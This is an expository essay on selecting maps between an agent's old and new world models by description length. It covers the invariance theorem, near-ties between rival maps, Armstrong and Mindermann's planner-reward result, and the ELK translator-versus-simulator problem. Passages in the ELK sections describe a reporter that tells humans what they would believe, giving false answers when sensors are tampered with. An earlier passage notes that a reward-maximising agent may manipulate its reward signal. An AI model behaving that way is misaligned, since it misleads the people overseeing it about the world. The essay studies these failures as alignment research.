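# Reference-machine dependence and near-ties when choosing the shortest map between world models

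## Choosing a map between two world models by its length

A world model, or ontology, is the set of states, transitions and observations an agent uses to describe its environment. A learning agent may replace its world model with another, as physicists replaced solid atoms with quantum fields. This is a problem when the agent's goal refers to things in the old model, because a goal about the movement of atoms cannot be evaluated in a state that contains no atoms. One remedy is a map, a function from the states of the new model to the states of the old one, that lets the agent keep using its old goal.

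Many maps between two world models are usually possible, and several may fit about equally well. One proposal is to choose the map with the shortest description, measured in bits. The mathematical theory of description length determines a length only up to a constant that depends on the reference machine, the universal computer whose program lengths one counts. Rival maps often differ by less than that constant, so the rule is less objective than its mathematical basis makes it look. Whether the proposal works therefore depends on how large a difference in bits is needed to choose one map over another.

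### Translating a goal

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) works through the problem on models small enough to write out in full. Its motivating example is an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. Once the agent adopts a quantum model, its utility function (the rule that assigns a number to each state by how desirable it is) is not defined on the new model's states.

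A designer could avoid this by defining the goal over the agent's inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised universal agent, works this way and maximises a number that arrives on its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. He also doesn't want to freeze the model, because programmers can assign utilities by hand only in a model they understand, and an agent confined to such a model is not very powerful.

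He restricts himself to finite-state models, which have a finite set of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation with probabilities that depend only on the new state. A model with n states is fully specified by an n by n table of transition probabilities for each action and one table of observation probabilities. The two models can be compared because they share the same actions and observations, which belong to the agent's body.

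Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one and U the old utility function. U is defined only on old states, so the map φ must go from new states to old ones. The translated goal is U∘φ, which applies φ to a new state and then U to the result. De Blanc lets φ be stochastic, so it can return a probability distribution over old states instead of a single state. The translated utility of a new state is then the average of U over that distribution.

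### Codes, programs and weights

To compare maps by length, one has to write them as strings of bits, usually with a prefix code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of four symbols with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. The stream 0111010110 can only be split into 0, 111, 0, 10 and 110, and a reader can recognise the end of each codeword on reaching it.

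By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^-l over all the codewords of a prefix code is at most 1, where l is a codeword's length in bits. In the example the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8, exactly 1. To prove the inequality, we can treat each codeword as the opening binary digits of a number between 0 and 1. A codeword of l bits then covers all the numbers whose expansion starts with it, an interval of width 2^-l. Two such intervals overlap only if one codeword begins the other, which a prefix code rules out, so the widths add up to at most 1. Conversely, any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality has a prefix code, which we can read off after laying the intervals end to end, longest first.

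The weights 2^-l, where l is the length of a codeword, are positive and sum to at most 1, so they can serve as a prior over whatever the codewords describe. If one description is k bits shorter than another, its prior weight is 2^k times larger, which is 1,024 times for ten bits and about a million times for twenty. Probabilities also determine the best code lengths. In Bédard's horse-race example, the average message is shortest when announcing the winner takes one bit for a favourite with probability 1/2 and six bits for an outsider with probability 1/64.

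Programs can serve as codewords too. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine print x and halt. The programs must be self-delimiting, which means that the machine can detect the end of a program without reading past it. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory, wanted the weight of x to be the chance that a computer fed random bits as its program would print x, which is the sum of 2 to the minus length over every program for x. Bédard shows that with ordinary programs this sum is infinite, because some machine prints x whatever its input, and every string then supplies another program for x. Self-delimiting programs form a prefix code, so Kraft's inequality keeps the total over all outputs at or below 1.

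The conditional version K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when y is already on the machine's work tape. For maps between world models, the natural quantity is K(φ | O₀, O₁). The agent already has both models, so their complexity alone should not lengthen the map's description. A map is a function, not a string, but this makes little difference here. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) extends the plain, non-self-delimiting version of the definition to computable functions, and a deterministic map between finite models is a finite table, which can be written as a string.

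No program can compute K for every string. Bédard argues that if one could, a short program could use it to search for the first string whose complexity exceeds some large number B. That search program would output the string while being shorter than B bits itself, which is a contradiction. In practice, people choose a code whose lengths they can calculate. *Measuring the Feasibility of Analogical Transfer using Complexity* (2022) does this, treating the computable length as an upper bound on K, up to an additive constant. It acknowledges that any choice of code introduces biases.

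A short map is no use if it gets everything wrong, so a two-part code counts the bits needed to state the map plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes. A longer map may give a shorter total if its list of corrections is short enough. The chain rule for K gives some support for splitting a description in two. Bédard states it as K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y | x*) + O(1), where x* is the shortest program for x. If x is the map and y is the data, their shortest joint description is as long as the shortest program for the map plus the shortest description of the data given that program, up to a constant.

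### Why shortness became the tie-breaker

If any map is allowed, one that fits well is easy to find. There are 4⁵, or 1,024, deterministic maps from five states to four, and the number grows exponentially with the size of the new model. In a large model, many of these maps will agree on every state the agent has visited and disagree about the rest. Some follow a rule, and others are lookup tables with arbitrary exceptions. A length penalty counts against the exceptions because the description has to list each one. In Bayesian terms, if two maps fit the evidence equally well, the odds between them are just the prior odds, which are 2^k to 1 in favor of the shorter map when it is k bits shorter.

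The best-known version of this argument in the study of AI concerns a map from a machine's model to a human's. The Alignment Research Center describes learning such a map as the core difficulty of its first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In it, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a system that predicts what a security camera will show, together with a "reporter" that answers questions about what is happening in the room. Two reporters can do equally well on every training question. One translates the predictor's internal variables into human concepts. The other works out what a human who watched the video would believe, and so gives false answers whenever someone has fooled the camera. The training data cannot separate them, so the choice depends on whatever penalty the designers add.

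Christiano and his co-authors first give the case for a complexity penalty. The simulator of human belief must contain the entire human model and a procedure for reasoning with it, whereas the translator needs only to state how each human concept appears in the predictor. But they then point out that the simulator's length depends only on the human model, while the translator's can grow with the size of the predictor. For a large enough predictor, the simulator is shorter even though it is the wrong reporter. They expect essentially every penalty of this kind to fail in the same way. So the shortest map can be the wrong one even when everyone agrees on the reference machine.

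There is also some doubt about whether 2^-length is a sensible measure of plausibility. The essay *notes on occam via solomonoff vs hierarchical bayes*, for instance, tries to derive the preference for simple theories from a hierarchical Bayesian prior instead. Here the weight is only what the rule assigns, and the corridor example below shows how much can depend on it.

### A corridor with one cell too many

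In de Blanc's example, the agent's old model is a corridor of four cells. The agent can move left or right, and it stays put if it moves into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks the agent should plainly go to the right end of the longer corridor. He allows, as a stretch, that it might stop one step short because the corridor is longer than expected.

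He chooses φ by the structure of the two models, without counting bits. The map should not depend on how the states are labelled, and it should be as close to an isomorphism, a perfect one-to-one match, as the models permit. He therefore also looks for a map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. If a new state is translated to the old model, the result of an action is predicted there and that result is translated back, the outcome should match what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold with the models exchanged, and the observations should agree too. He measures each mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions coincide and grows without limit as the probability the approximation gives to something that happens approaches zero. The best pair of maps minimises the sum of these divergences.

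This score resembles the second part of a two-part code, which encodes what the map gets wrong. Nothing in it corresponds to the first part, so it does not penalise a map for being full of awkward fractions. In a comment thread on Peter de Blanc's paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one reader liked the idea of minimising differences and likened it to Occam's razor, but saw no reason given for this particular measure, which is not symmetric between the two distributions it compares.

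De Blanc searched by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. Ten runs found several local optima, and he prints the best. That map sends the new end cells to the old end cells, new cell 2 to old cell 2 and new cell 4 to old cell 3. It sends the middle cell to old cell 2 with probability 0.503 and to old cell 3 with probability 0.496. Composed with the goal, it gives utility 1 to the right-hand cell and 0 to all the others, which matches intuition. De Blanc also observes that mapping a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds less well for the middle cell, which by his figures returns to itself with probability 0.276 and lands on new cell 2 or new cell 4 with probability about 0.36 each.

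A deterministic map cannot split the middle cell, so it must send the whole cell to either old cell 2 or old cell 3. The two candidates are A = (1,2,2,3,4) and B = (1,2,3,3,4), where the five numbers are the old cells assigned to new cells 1 to 5. Neither map appears in de Blanc's paper.

| New cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell under A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Old cell under B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
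| Old cell under the hill-climbed map | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, about evenly | 3 | 4 |

Five cells and two actions give ten transitions to predict, and each map gets two of them wrong. Map A matches both new cell 2 and new cell 3 to old cell 2. When the agent moves right from new cell 2, A predicts old cell 3, but the agent arrives in new cell 3, which corresponds to old cell 2 under A. A also fails on a move left from new cell 3. Map B fails on a move right from new cell 3 and a move left from new cell 4. Both maps get every observation right.

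No map that respects the observations has fewer errors than A and B. Such a map must send new cells 1 and 5 to the two old ends and each of the three middle cells to old cell 2 or 3, so there are eight such maps. A and B have two errors each, and the other six have between four and eight. If the map need not respect the observations, (1,2,3,4,4) gets only one transition wrong, but it sends new cell 4, where the agent sees no end, to the old right end.

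A and B are also mirror images, since reversing both corridors and swapping left with right turns A into B. De Blanc's score sums over both actions and all observations, so it is the same for A and B, as is any other score that depends only on the models' structure and treats left and right alike. Simple ways of counting bits also give a tie. As a plain table, each map takes five two-bit entries. Each map gets two of the ten transitions wrong, and there are 45 possible pairs, so once the number of errors is known, identifying them takes about 5.5 bits for either map. Some codes give A and B different lengths, but nothing in the corridor itself favours either map.

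The choice between A and B doesn't affect the goal de Blanc chose, because "be in old cell 4" becomes "be in new cell 5" under both maps. The goal "be in old cell 3", however, becomes "be in new cell 4" under A and "be in new cell 3 or new cell 4" under B. An agent in this corridor can stand still only at the ends, so in the old model it could be in cell 3 on at most every other step. The same limit applies to new cell 4 under A, but under B the agent can move back and forth between new cells 3 and 4 and meet its goal on every step. The hill-climbed map gives new cell 3 a utility of about one half, so the same movement gives an average utility of about three quarters per step. For the goal "be in old cell 2", A and B swap roles.

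## What the invariance theorem proves about two competing maps

The corridor maps A and B are equally long under simple codes, but other codes can make either one shorter. The invariance theorem limits how much a description length can change when the reference machine changes. Three people arrived at it independently in the 1960s. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, derived a sequence's prior probability from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it, and discussed informally how far such probabilities depend on the machine. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English text of a 1965 paper, proved the theorem as part of a way to measure the information in a single object. Gregory Chaitin's version dates from 1966. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native"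 to Computer Science?*, credit all three but note that Solomonoff's proof was only an informal argument.

### The theorem and its proof

Kolmogorov stated the theorem in conditional form, with one object to describe and another that the machine already has. For our purposes the object to describe is a map φ, and the machine already has the old model O₀ and the new model O₁. Let U and V be two reference machines, and let the emulation length e(U,V) be the number of extra bits U needs in order to run V's programs. Then, for every map and every pair of models,

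K_U(φ | O₀, O₁) ≤ K_V(φ | O₀, O₁) + e(U,V).

Bédard proves this by building a suitable U. All self-delimiting machines can be listed in a computable order T₁, T₂, and so on. U reads the index of a machine on this list and then simulates that machine on the rest of the program. U has to detect where the index ends, so the program encodes a d-bit index as d ones, a zero and then the index itself, which takes 2d + 1 bits.

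V is on the list. Let q be the shortest program that makes V print φ when the two models are on its work tape. If we put V's index in front of q and run the result on U with the same models on the tape, U imitates V step by step and prints φ. This program is 2d + 1 bits longer than q, and the shortest program for φ on U cannot be longer than this one, so e(U,V) is at most 2d + 1. V's index does not depend on the map or the models, because the models enter the proof only as the contents of a tape that the imitated machine reads.

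The size of the constant depends on small choices in the design of U. An index of 100 bits takes 201 bits in this scheme. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff describe a shorter encoding that gives the length of the index first, and it would take 115. In their simplest version of the proof, U reads the index as a string of zeros whose length equals the index, so the same index would take more than 10²⁹ bits.

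The conditional form is the right one for maps, but it makes the constant e(U,V) matter more. Conditioning on both models can make the description of a map much shorter, while e(U,V) does not change. A constant of 200 bits is small compared with a description of two world models, but it may be larger than the description of a map between them.

### An interpreter in each direction

The extra bits are an interpreter, a program that runs programs written for another machine. If U's language is LISP, then e(U,V) is the length of an interpreter, written in LISP, for V's language.

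Exchanging U and V gives a second inequality with its own constant, e(V,U), and the two constants can be very different. Suppose that V is the same as U except that it has a built-in library of routines, 10,000 bits long and impossible to compress. A program for V starts with 1 if it ignores the library, in which case V runs the rest exactly as U would, and with 0 if it uses the library. V can therefore run any of U's programs with one extra bit. To run V's programs, U needs an interpreter that contains the whole library, which takes about 10,000 bits. A much shorter interpreter can't exist, because a short program for V can print the library, and U could run that program through the interpreter to print the library in far fewer than 10,000 bits.

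Some universal machines cannot imitate every other machine with only a constant increase in program length. Bédard gives the example of a machine that can imitate any other but needs the imitated program written as a row of ones, as many as the program's number. A 20-bit program then becomes more than a million ones, and the increase grows with program length, so no constant covers it. The invariance theorem holds for machines that can imitate any other with a constant number of extra bits, which Bédard calls additively optimal, and a reference machine has to be one of these.

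Schnorr (1974), in *Optimal Enumerations and Optimal Gödel Numberings*, proved that optimal machines are more alike than the two inequalities require. His programs need not be self-delimiting, and he called a machine optimal if a computable procedure can translate any other machine's programs into programs for it by adding a constant number of bits. For any two optimal machines, he constructed a computable one-to-one pairing between all the programs of one and all the programs of the other. Paired programs have the same output, and their lengths differ by at most a constant. Changing the machine therefore amounts to renaming all the programs that print a map, not only the shortest one.

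Schnorr also proved that no optimal machine is the best. Every optimal machine has many programs that duplicate others. Deleting some of the duplicates moves the remaining programs up the list and gives another optimal machine, on which the lowest program numbers are smaller by a constant factor. So we can't choose a reference machine by asking for the one with the shortest programs.

He also built a machine on which every output has a program at most one bit longer than on a given optimal machine, although no computable procedure translates other machines' programs into its language. The last digit of a program on this machine determines whether its output is even or odd, so a translator would reveal the parity of a program's output before anyone had run it. No such translator can exist, because one could write a program that computes its own translation and then prints a number of the opposite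 parity. An interpreter is therefore sufficient for the inequality but not necessary, and the difference between program lengths on two machines may be smaller than the length of the shortest interpreter.

### From one length to a choice between two

Let a and b be two maps between the same models, and let b be longer than a by g bits on U. A move to V can shorten b by at most e(U,V) bits and lengthen a by at most e(V,U) bits. Therefore

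K_V(b) − K_V(a) ≥ g − e(U,V) − e(V,U).

If the bit gap g exceeds e(U,V) + e(V,U), the right-hand side is positive, so b is also longer on V. If g is below that sum, the right-hand side is negative, and the theorem does not rule out b being shorter on V.

Kolmogorov expected the results of different reasonable ways of programming to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. As an illustration, let e(U,V) be 300 bits and e(V,U) be 200 bits, for a sum of 500. The table compares map a with two maps that are longer on U, map b by 40 bits and map c by 600 bits.

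| Map | Length on U | Possible lengths on V |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1,000 | 700 to 1,200 |
| b | 1,040 | 740 to 1,240 |
| c | 1,600 | 1,300 to 1,800 |

Map c is at least 100 bits longer than a on V. Map b may be anywhere from 460 bits shorter than a on V to 540 bits longer. But on U, b is 40 bits longer than a, which gives prior odds of about a trillion to one in favor of a. Most people would take those odds as conclusive if they knew only about U.

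Kolmogorov meant the theorem for quantities so large that the constant is negligible. He thought the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* was, for practical purposes, uniquely defined, but that it was meaningless to ask how much information the sequence 0110 carries about the sequence 1100. A corridor map written as a plain table takes ten bits, so it is much closer to the short sequences.

The sum is also specific to one pair of machines. Someone who considers several machines reasonable has to use the largest sum among all pairs of them. If every optimal machine is allowed, there is no largest sum, and one can build machines to reverse a given choice.

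### Why prediction can live with the constant

According to *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, a memorial article, Solomonoff discovered complexity as a by-product of looking for one prior that could replace every actual prior in Bayes's rule. His goal was prediction, where a constant of a few hundred bits does little harm.

A simplified predictor is enough to show this. It predicts a computable sequence of zeros and ones, and it starts by giving every such sequence the weight 2^-K, where K is the sequence's complexity. At each step it predicts the symbol with more of the remaining weight behind it, then discards every sequence that had the wrong symbol. Each error removes at least half of the remaining weight, because the predicted symbol had at least half behind it. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, so at most 2^-m is left after m errors. The true sequence is never discarded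 and has weight 2^-K, so m cannot exceed its complexity K.

The complexity of the true sequence is at most e(V,U) bits larger on V than on U. With the numbers above, the guarantee on V allows 200 more errors than the one on U, whether the sequence has a thousand symbols or a billion. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents error bounds for Solomonoff's full predictor, which also handles sequences that involve chance. Data can overcome a poor prior in that setting too. A hypothesis that starts 200 bits behind its rival catches up after 200 observations to which it gave twice the rival's probability.

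Rathmanner and Hutter argue that, from a purely utilitarian point of view, only predictions matter, not the models behind them. This is reasonable when the utility of each outcome is already settled, but when an agent is translating its goal, the map determines those utilities. Two maps can be consistent with the same predictions and still send the agent to different places, as A and B do for the goal "be in old cell 3".

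### Why data cannot break the tie

In *Inductive reasoning and Kolmogorov complexity*, Li and Vitanyi (1989) write Bayes's formula so that the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to the data. For two hypotheses, the odds after seeing the data are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability the first hypothesis gave to the data divided by the probability the second gave.

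An agent that has adopted the five-cell model predicts its observations from that model alone. The map only assigns an old state to each new one, so the model gives the same probability to everything the agent could ever see whether it is paired with map A or map B. The likelihood ratio between the two pairings therefore stays at 1 however many observations the agent makes. If the prior favored one map by 40 bits, the posterior will too, and if V would have favored the other map by 40 bits, no experience will expose the disagreement.

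Experience does affect a map's score if the agent uses the map to translate its current cell, predicts its next observation with the old model, and counts the errors. Under A, the old model wrongly predicts the left end when the agent steps left from new cell 3. Under B, it wrongly predicts the right end when the agent steps right from new cell 3. Neither map leads to any other visible error, so an agent that keeps moving between new cells 3 and 4 would accumulate errors only for B, and one that keeps moving between new cells 2 and 3 would accumulate them only for A. Because the count depends on where the agent has walked, it is hard to see it as evidence about which old cell the middle cell corresponds to. The maps still tie if the agent walks evenly in both directions.

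Another response is to keep all the maps. Li and Vitanyi recount the advice of Epicurus, who held that we should keep every explanation that agrees with the phenomena and that preferring one would be unscientific. Solomonoff's predictor keeps them all by adding up their weights. An agent could likewise average the utilities its maps give, but the average would still depend on the machine. For the goal "be in old cell 3", new cell 3 has utility 0 under A and 1 under B. If these are the only maps, the average is about 0.999 when B is ten bits shorter on U, but about 0.001 when A is ten bits shorter on V.

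### Gaps that grow and gaps that stay bounded

More experience doesn't change the gap in length between the two maps, so whether the gap exceeds the threshold depends on the maps and the models. The constants e(U,V) and e(V,U), which set the threshold, stay the same as the models get larger. A gap that grows in proportion to the size of the models will therefore exceed the threshold quite early in that growth.

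Suppose there are two maps between a new corridor of n cells and an old one of four cells. One is a rule that takes 100 bits to state for any n. The other is an arbitrary table of n two-bit entries. There are 2^(2n) such tables but fewer than 2^(2n−10) programs shorter than 2n − 10 bits, so fewer than one table in a thousand has a program that short. Bédard notes that this kind of count still holds when the machine has other information available, such as the two models. For nearly every table, the shortest program is therefore at least 2n − 110 bits longer than the rule. With the 500-bit threshold from the example above, 306 cells are enough to make the rule shorter on both U and V.

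Many competing maps differ less from the rule than a random table does. Suppose the second map follows the same rule except at one arbitrary cell. Stating the exception takes about log₂ n bits to locate the cell, plus a bit or two for the new value, or roughly 21 bits in a model with a million states. This gap also grows without limit as n increases, but it would reach 500 bits only in a model with about 2^500 states. Thirty arbitrary exceptions among a million states take about 540 bits, so the rule without them would be shorter on both U and V.

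The count shows that nearly all tables are long, but not which ones. Chaitin proved that for any sound formal theory there is a number N, roughly the complexity of the theory, such that the theory can't prove of any string that its complexity is greater than N. Bédard suggests 5,000 bits as a possible figure for the standard axioms of set theory, as an example. An upper bound on a map's length is easy to establish by finding a short program, but proving that b is longer than a by more than the threshold requires a lower bound on the length of b, and the theory can't prove one above N. So for large maps, a mathematician may be confident that the gap between two maps exceeds the threshold and still be unable to prove it.

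A growing gap in length also shows only which map is shorter, not whether it is the right one. For the two reporters in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, any two reference machines would agree on which is shorter once the predictor was large enough, but the shorter reporter would be the wrong one.

For other pairs of maps, the gap in length stays bounded however large the models get. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2008) state in *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective* that applying a fixed computable function to an object raises its complexity, plain or conditional, by at most a constant that does not depend on the object. Reversing both corridors is such a function, since it needs only the map and the lengths of the corridors, which the machine already has. It turns A into B and B into A, so on any one machine the lengths of the two maps differ by at most the length of a short reversing routine.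 The same routine works for a mirror-image pair of maps between corridors of any length, so the bound is no larger for five million cells than for five. Two nearly identical machines might have a threshold low enough for such a gap to exceed it. For any other pair of machines, making the models larger does not bring the gap above the threshold.

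## Why competing maps often differ by only a few bits

Reversing a corridor can turn a map into a rival of nearly the same length. Several other methods work for almost any two world models, and each also uses a short routine that converts one map into the other.

### Renaming the old states

Let s be a computable permutation of the old states, a rule that swaps their names around without merging any of them. Applying s after φ gives another map, s∘φ. To print it, a program can run the shortest program for φ, run the shortest program for s and combine the results. So K(s∘φ) is at most K(φ) + K(s) plus the length of the combining routine, which is O(1) because it is the same for all maps. A program that has s can also find its inverse by trying each old state in turn, and applying the inverse to s∘φ gives φ back. The inequality therefore holds in both directions:

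|K(s∘φ) − K(φ)| ≤ K(s) + O(1).

The same bound holds when the machine already has both models, but how tight it is depends on s. There are 499,500 ways to exchange two states out of a thousand, so specifying one takes about 19 bits. Specifying an arbitrary permutation of a thousand states takes about 8,500 bits, so the bound allows a large gap.

Most renamings spoil the fit between the models, except for symmetries of the old model, which leave every transition and observation probability unchanged. Suppose the old model contains a coin sealed in a box, where it never moves and no sensor can detect it. The new model represents the coin by a particle that is either up or down. One map sends up to heads and another sends up to tails. They fit equally well, and their lengths differ by at most the length of a routine that swaps two names, but they give opposite meanings to the goal "the coin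 shows heads". With ten sealed coins there are 1,024 such maps. Ten bits are enough to specify which coins to flip to turn one map into another, so the lengths of any two differ by at most about ten bits plus a constant.

De Blanc's goals concern the world, so they can depend on a difference that the agent never observes. Excluding goals about things that no sensor can detect would avoid the problem, but it would rule out those that do. The freedom to rename things also makes it hard to define a natural reference machine.

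### Changing one entry

A patched map agrees with φ everywhere except at one new state. With n new states and m old ones, specifying that state and its changed value takes about log₂ n + log₂ m bits, plus a constant for the routine that applies the patch. A patch of the same size turns the patched map back into φ, so the lengths of their shortest descriptions differ by at most about this amount.

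| New states | Old states | Bits to change one entry | Maps that differ from φ in one entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4.3 | 15 |
| 1 million | 100 | 26.6 | 99 million |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 | 49.8 | about 10¹⁵ |

Some patches take fewer bits than the table suggests, because a program can name certain states briefly, such as the first or last. Ten arbitrary patches in the largest model need about 480 bits in total, since their order doesn't matter. With the illustrative threshold of 500 bits, a map with ten arbitrary errors would still be in a near-tie with the original map.

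A gap of 50 bits gives odds of about 10¹⁵ to one in favor of φ over any particular patched map. But there are also about 10¹⁵ patched maps, so their combined weight is roughly that of φ multiplied by 2^-c, where c is the length of the patching routine in bits. If c is 10, the odds in favor of φ over all of them together are only about a thousand to one.

Observations rule out few of these rivals, because most patches in a trillion-state model fall on states that the agent has never visited. Such a patch can still greatly affect the goal. If it maps an unvisited state to the old state with the highest utility, an agent that adopts the patched map has a reason to go to that unvisited state.

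### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that near-ties arise in a related problem, inferring what a person wants from what the person does. Because people make systematic mistakes, an observer has to infer both a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores each action in each state between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. Behaviour is a policy π, a function from states to actions. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

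Three degenerate pairs are compatible with any policy:

- The planner outputs π whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero everywhere. On this account the person wants nothing.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for any other. The person is then perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for the action that π takes and 0 for any other. The person then does the worst thing available every time.

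The proof that these pairs are short starts from the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. A program can apply that pair's planner to its reward to get π, and a short routine can then build any of the three degenerate pairs from π. So each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest compatible pair, where c is the most bits these routines add. If c is 100 and the simplest pair takes a million bits, no degenerate pair takes more than 1,000,100.

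A similar argument applies to the true pair (p, R). Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of a reward function and then applies p to the result. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour, because the two reversals cancel. Reversing the signs again restores the original pair, so the two lengths differ by at most c. An observer therefore can't use length to determine whether a person wants something or wants its opposite.

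Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate such a reversal with a poker game. Alice holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have concluded that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

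### What the theorem assumes

The observer in the theorem knows the environment and the whole policy, so more observation can't help. The planner can be any function from rewards to policies, and a planner-reward pair only has to reproduce the behaviour. The result also depends on the language used to measure length. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if the routines in the proof never add more than c bits. For objects with finite descriptions, every additively optimal machine is c-reasonable for some c, because the routines are computable. Whether c is small is a matter of judgement. They accept that in a contrived language the true pair could have the one-symbol code 0 while every other pair has an extremely long code.

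The proof also doesn't establish how long the true pair is. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is well above the minimum length, because it has to include many details of human bias that the policy alone doesn't determine, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. They support this with evidence that people in different cultures, and even the same person at different times, judge rationality differently.

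Applying the construction to physics gives a reason to question the conjecture. A history of the world can be split into laws and initial conditions, and this split also has degenerate versions, such as a law that prints the whole history with no initial conditions. Most physicists would expect the ordinary laws and initial conditions to be about as short as any alternative, so the ordinary account would nearly tie with the degenerate ones. If the same were true of human behaviour, length would fail to select the true pair but would not count heavily against it.

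Changing the measure of length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann consider Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. The pair with zero reward is still short by this measure because it runs about as fast as the policy. Penalising only the planner or only the reward also fails, since each degenerate pair makes one of them trivial. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could build others by using one degenerate pair in some states and another in the rest.

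### How much of this applies to maps

The theorem doesn't apply directly to maps between world models. Armstrong and Mindermann fix the policy and let both the planner and the reward function vary. In goal translation, the old model and the utility function are fixed, and the only unknown is the map, which has to fit the transitions and observations of both models. The theorem would have a close analogue if someone knew only the utilities of the new states and had to recover both the old goal and the map. They could then use the new utilities as the old goal and choose a map that leaves every state unchanged.

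The method of proof does carry over, with renaming by a symmetry in place of reversing the signs of the planner and the reward. Such a renaming turns every acceptable map into another acceptable map.

As with the degenerate pairs, a short routine can build some maps from what every candidate shares, which here is the two models. A program with both models on its tape can list every deterministic map between them, count the transitions and observations each one gets wrong, and print the first map with the fewest errors. The program's length doesn't depend on the size of the models, so some best-fitting map always has a description of constant length, however irregular its table looks. Printing the thousandth map on a list ordered by error takes about ten more bits, plus a few to mark the end of the number. Changing one instruction makes the program print the worst-fitting map instead. Any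 two maps that short rules can pick out in this way differ in description length by at most a constant.

This argument depends on ignoring running time. A search over maps from n states to m has to go through mⁿ tables, and the logarithm of mⁿ is n log₂ m, the number of bits in the table. So under Levin's measure, searching for the map scores no lower than writing out the table.

### A translator and a simulator of human belief

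In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the wrong map can also come from a short routine. Christiano and colleagues represent the predictor and the human as Bayes nets, networks of variables that each depend on some of the others. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each position in space, while the human has one for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "out of the country". The translator sets the human's variable by checking the positions.

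The simulator of human belief is a map in the same sense as the translator. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a competition on eliciting latent knowledge, describes it as a map that translates the observations correctly and fills in everything else by inference in the human's net. Scoring maps by fit can even favor the simulator. Christiano and colleagues consider a state X in which someone has tampered with the sensors so that the human sees what state Y would produce. The map that best reproduces the human model's dynamics sends X to Y. De Blanc's score also rewards a map for reproducing the old model's dynamics, so it could favor the same wrong map.

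The simulator is also short. If the machine already has both models and the human reasons by exact inference, the simulator needs only one routine to read off the observations and another to perform inference. Its length then doesn't grow with either model, and the translator can be shorter by at most the length of those two routines. The argument for a complexity penalty, that the simulator must contain the whole human model, holds only if the simulator's length includes that model.

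The translator's length depends on how far apart the models are. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents the world in low-level physics and a question about how many people are in a room. The translator may have to identify atoms from fields, then molecules, then solid bodies, and finally people. They concede that this can't continue forever, because the physical world has finite complexity. If each layer added 100 bits, a translator that started 500 bits shorter than the competing map would be 500 bits longer after ten layers. Under the illustrative threshold, the invariance theorem would not settle the choice anywhere between those two points.

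One reply is that the simulator should grow too. A larger budget for training the predictor also allows more AI help for the human, so the simulator has to imitate someone who has learned more. This weakens the claim that the simulator's length stays constant but doesn't establish which reporter grows faster.

Christiano and colleagues also suggest counting the reporter and the predictor together. For someone who knows the human model, a description of how the two models correspond also reveals much about the predictor, so the same bits could help specify both the reporter and the predictor. For Kolmogorov complexity, however, the chain rule makes this equivalent, up to a constant, to measuring the reporter's length given the shortest program for the predictor. Combined length therefore gives the translator no advantage beyond what it has under conditional length. Counting the two together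 could still matter for neural networks, where a designer counts parameters and has no access to the shortest program.

One proposal is to penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. The translator relies on details of one predictor, while the simulator needs only the video, so it works with many predictors. But a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by memorising what one predictor looks like, making a few spot checks, and giving nonsense answers if they fail, so that it works only with that predictor. Memorising the predictor takes many bits if its description is long, but a predictor that applies the same physical laws to a huge number of atoms may have a short description.

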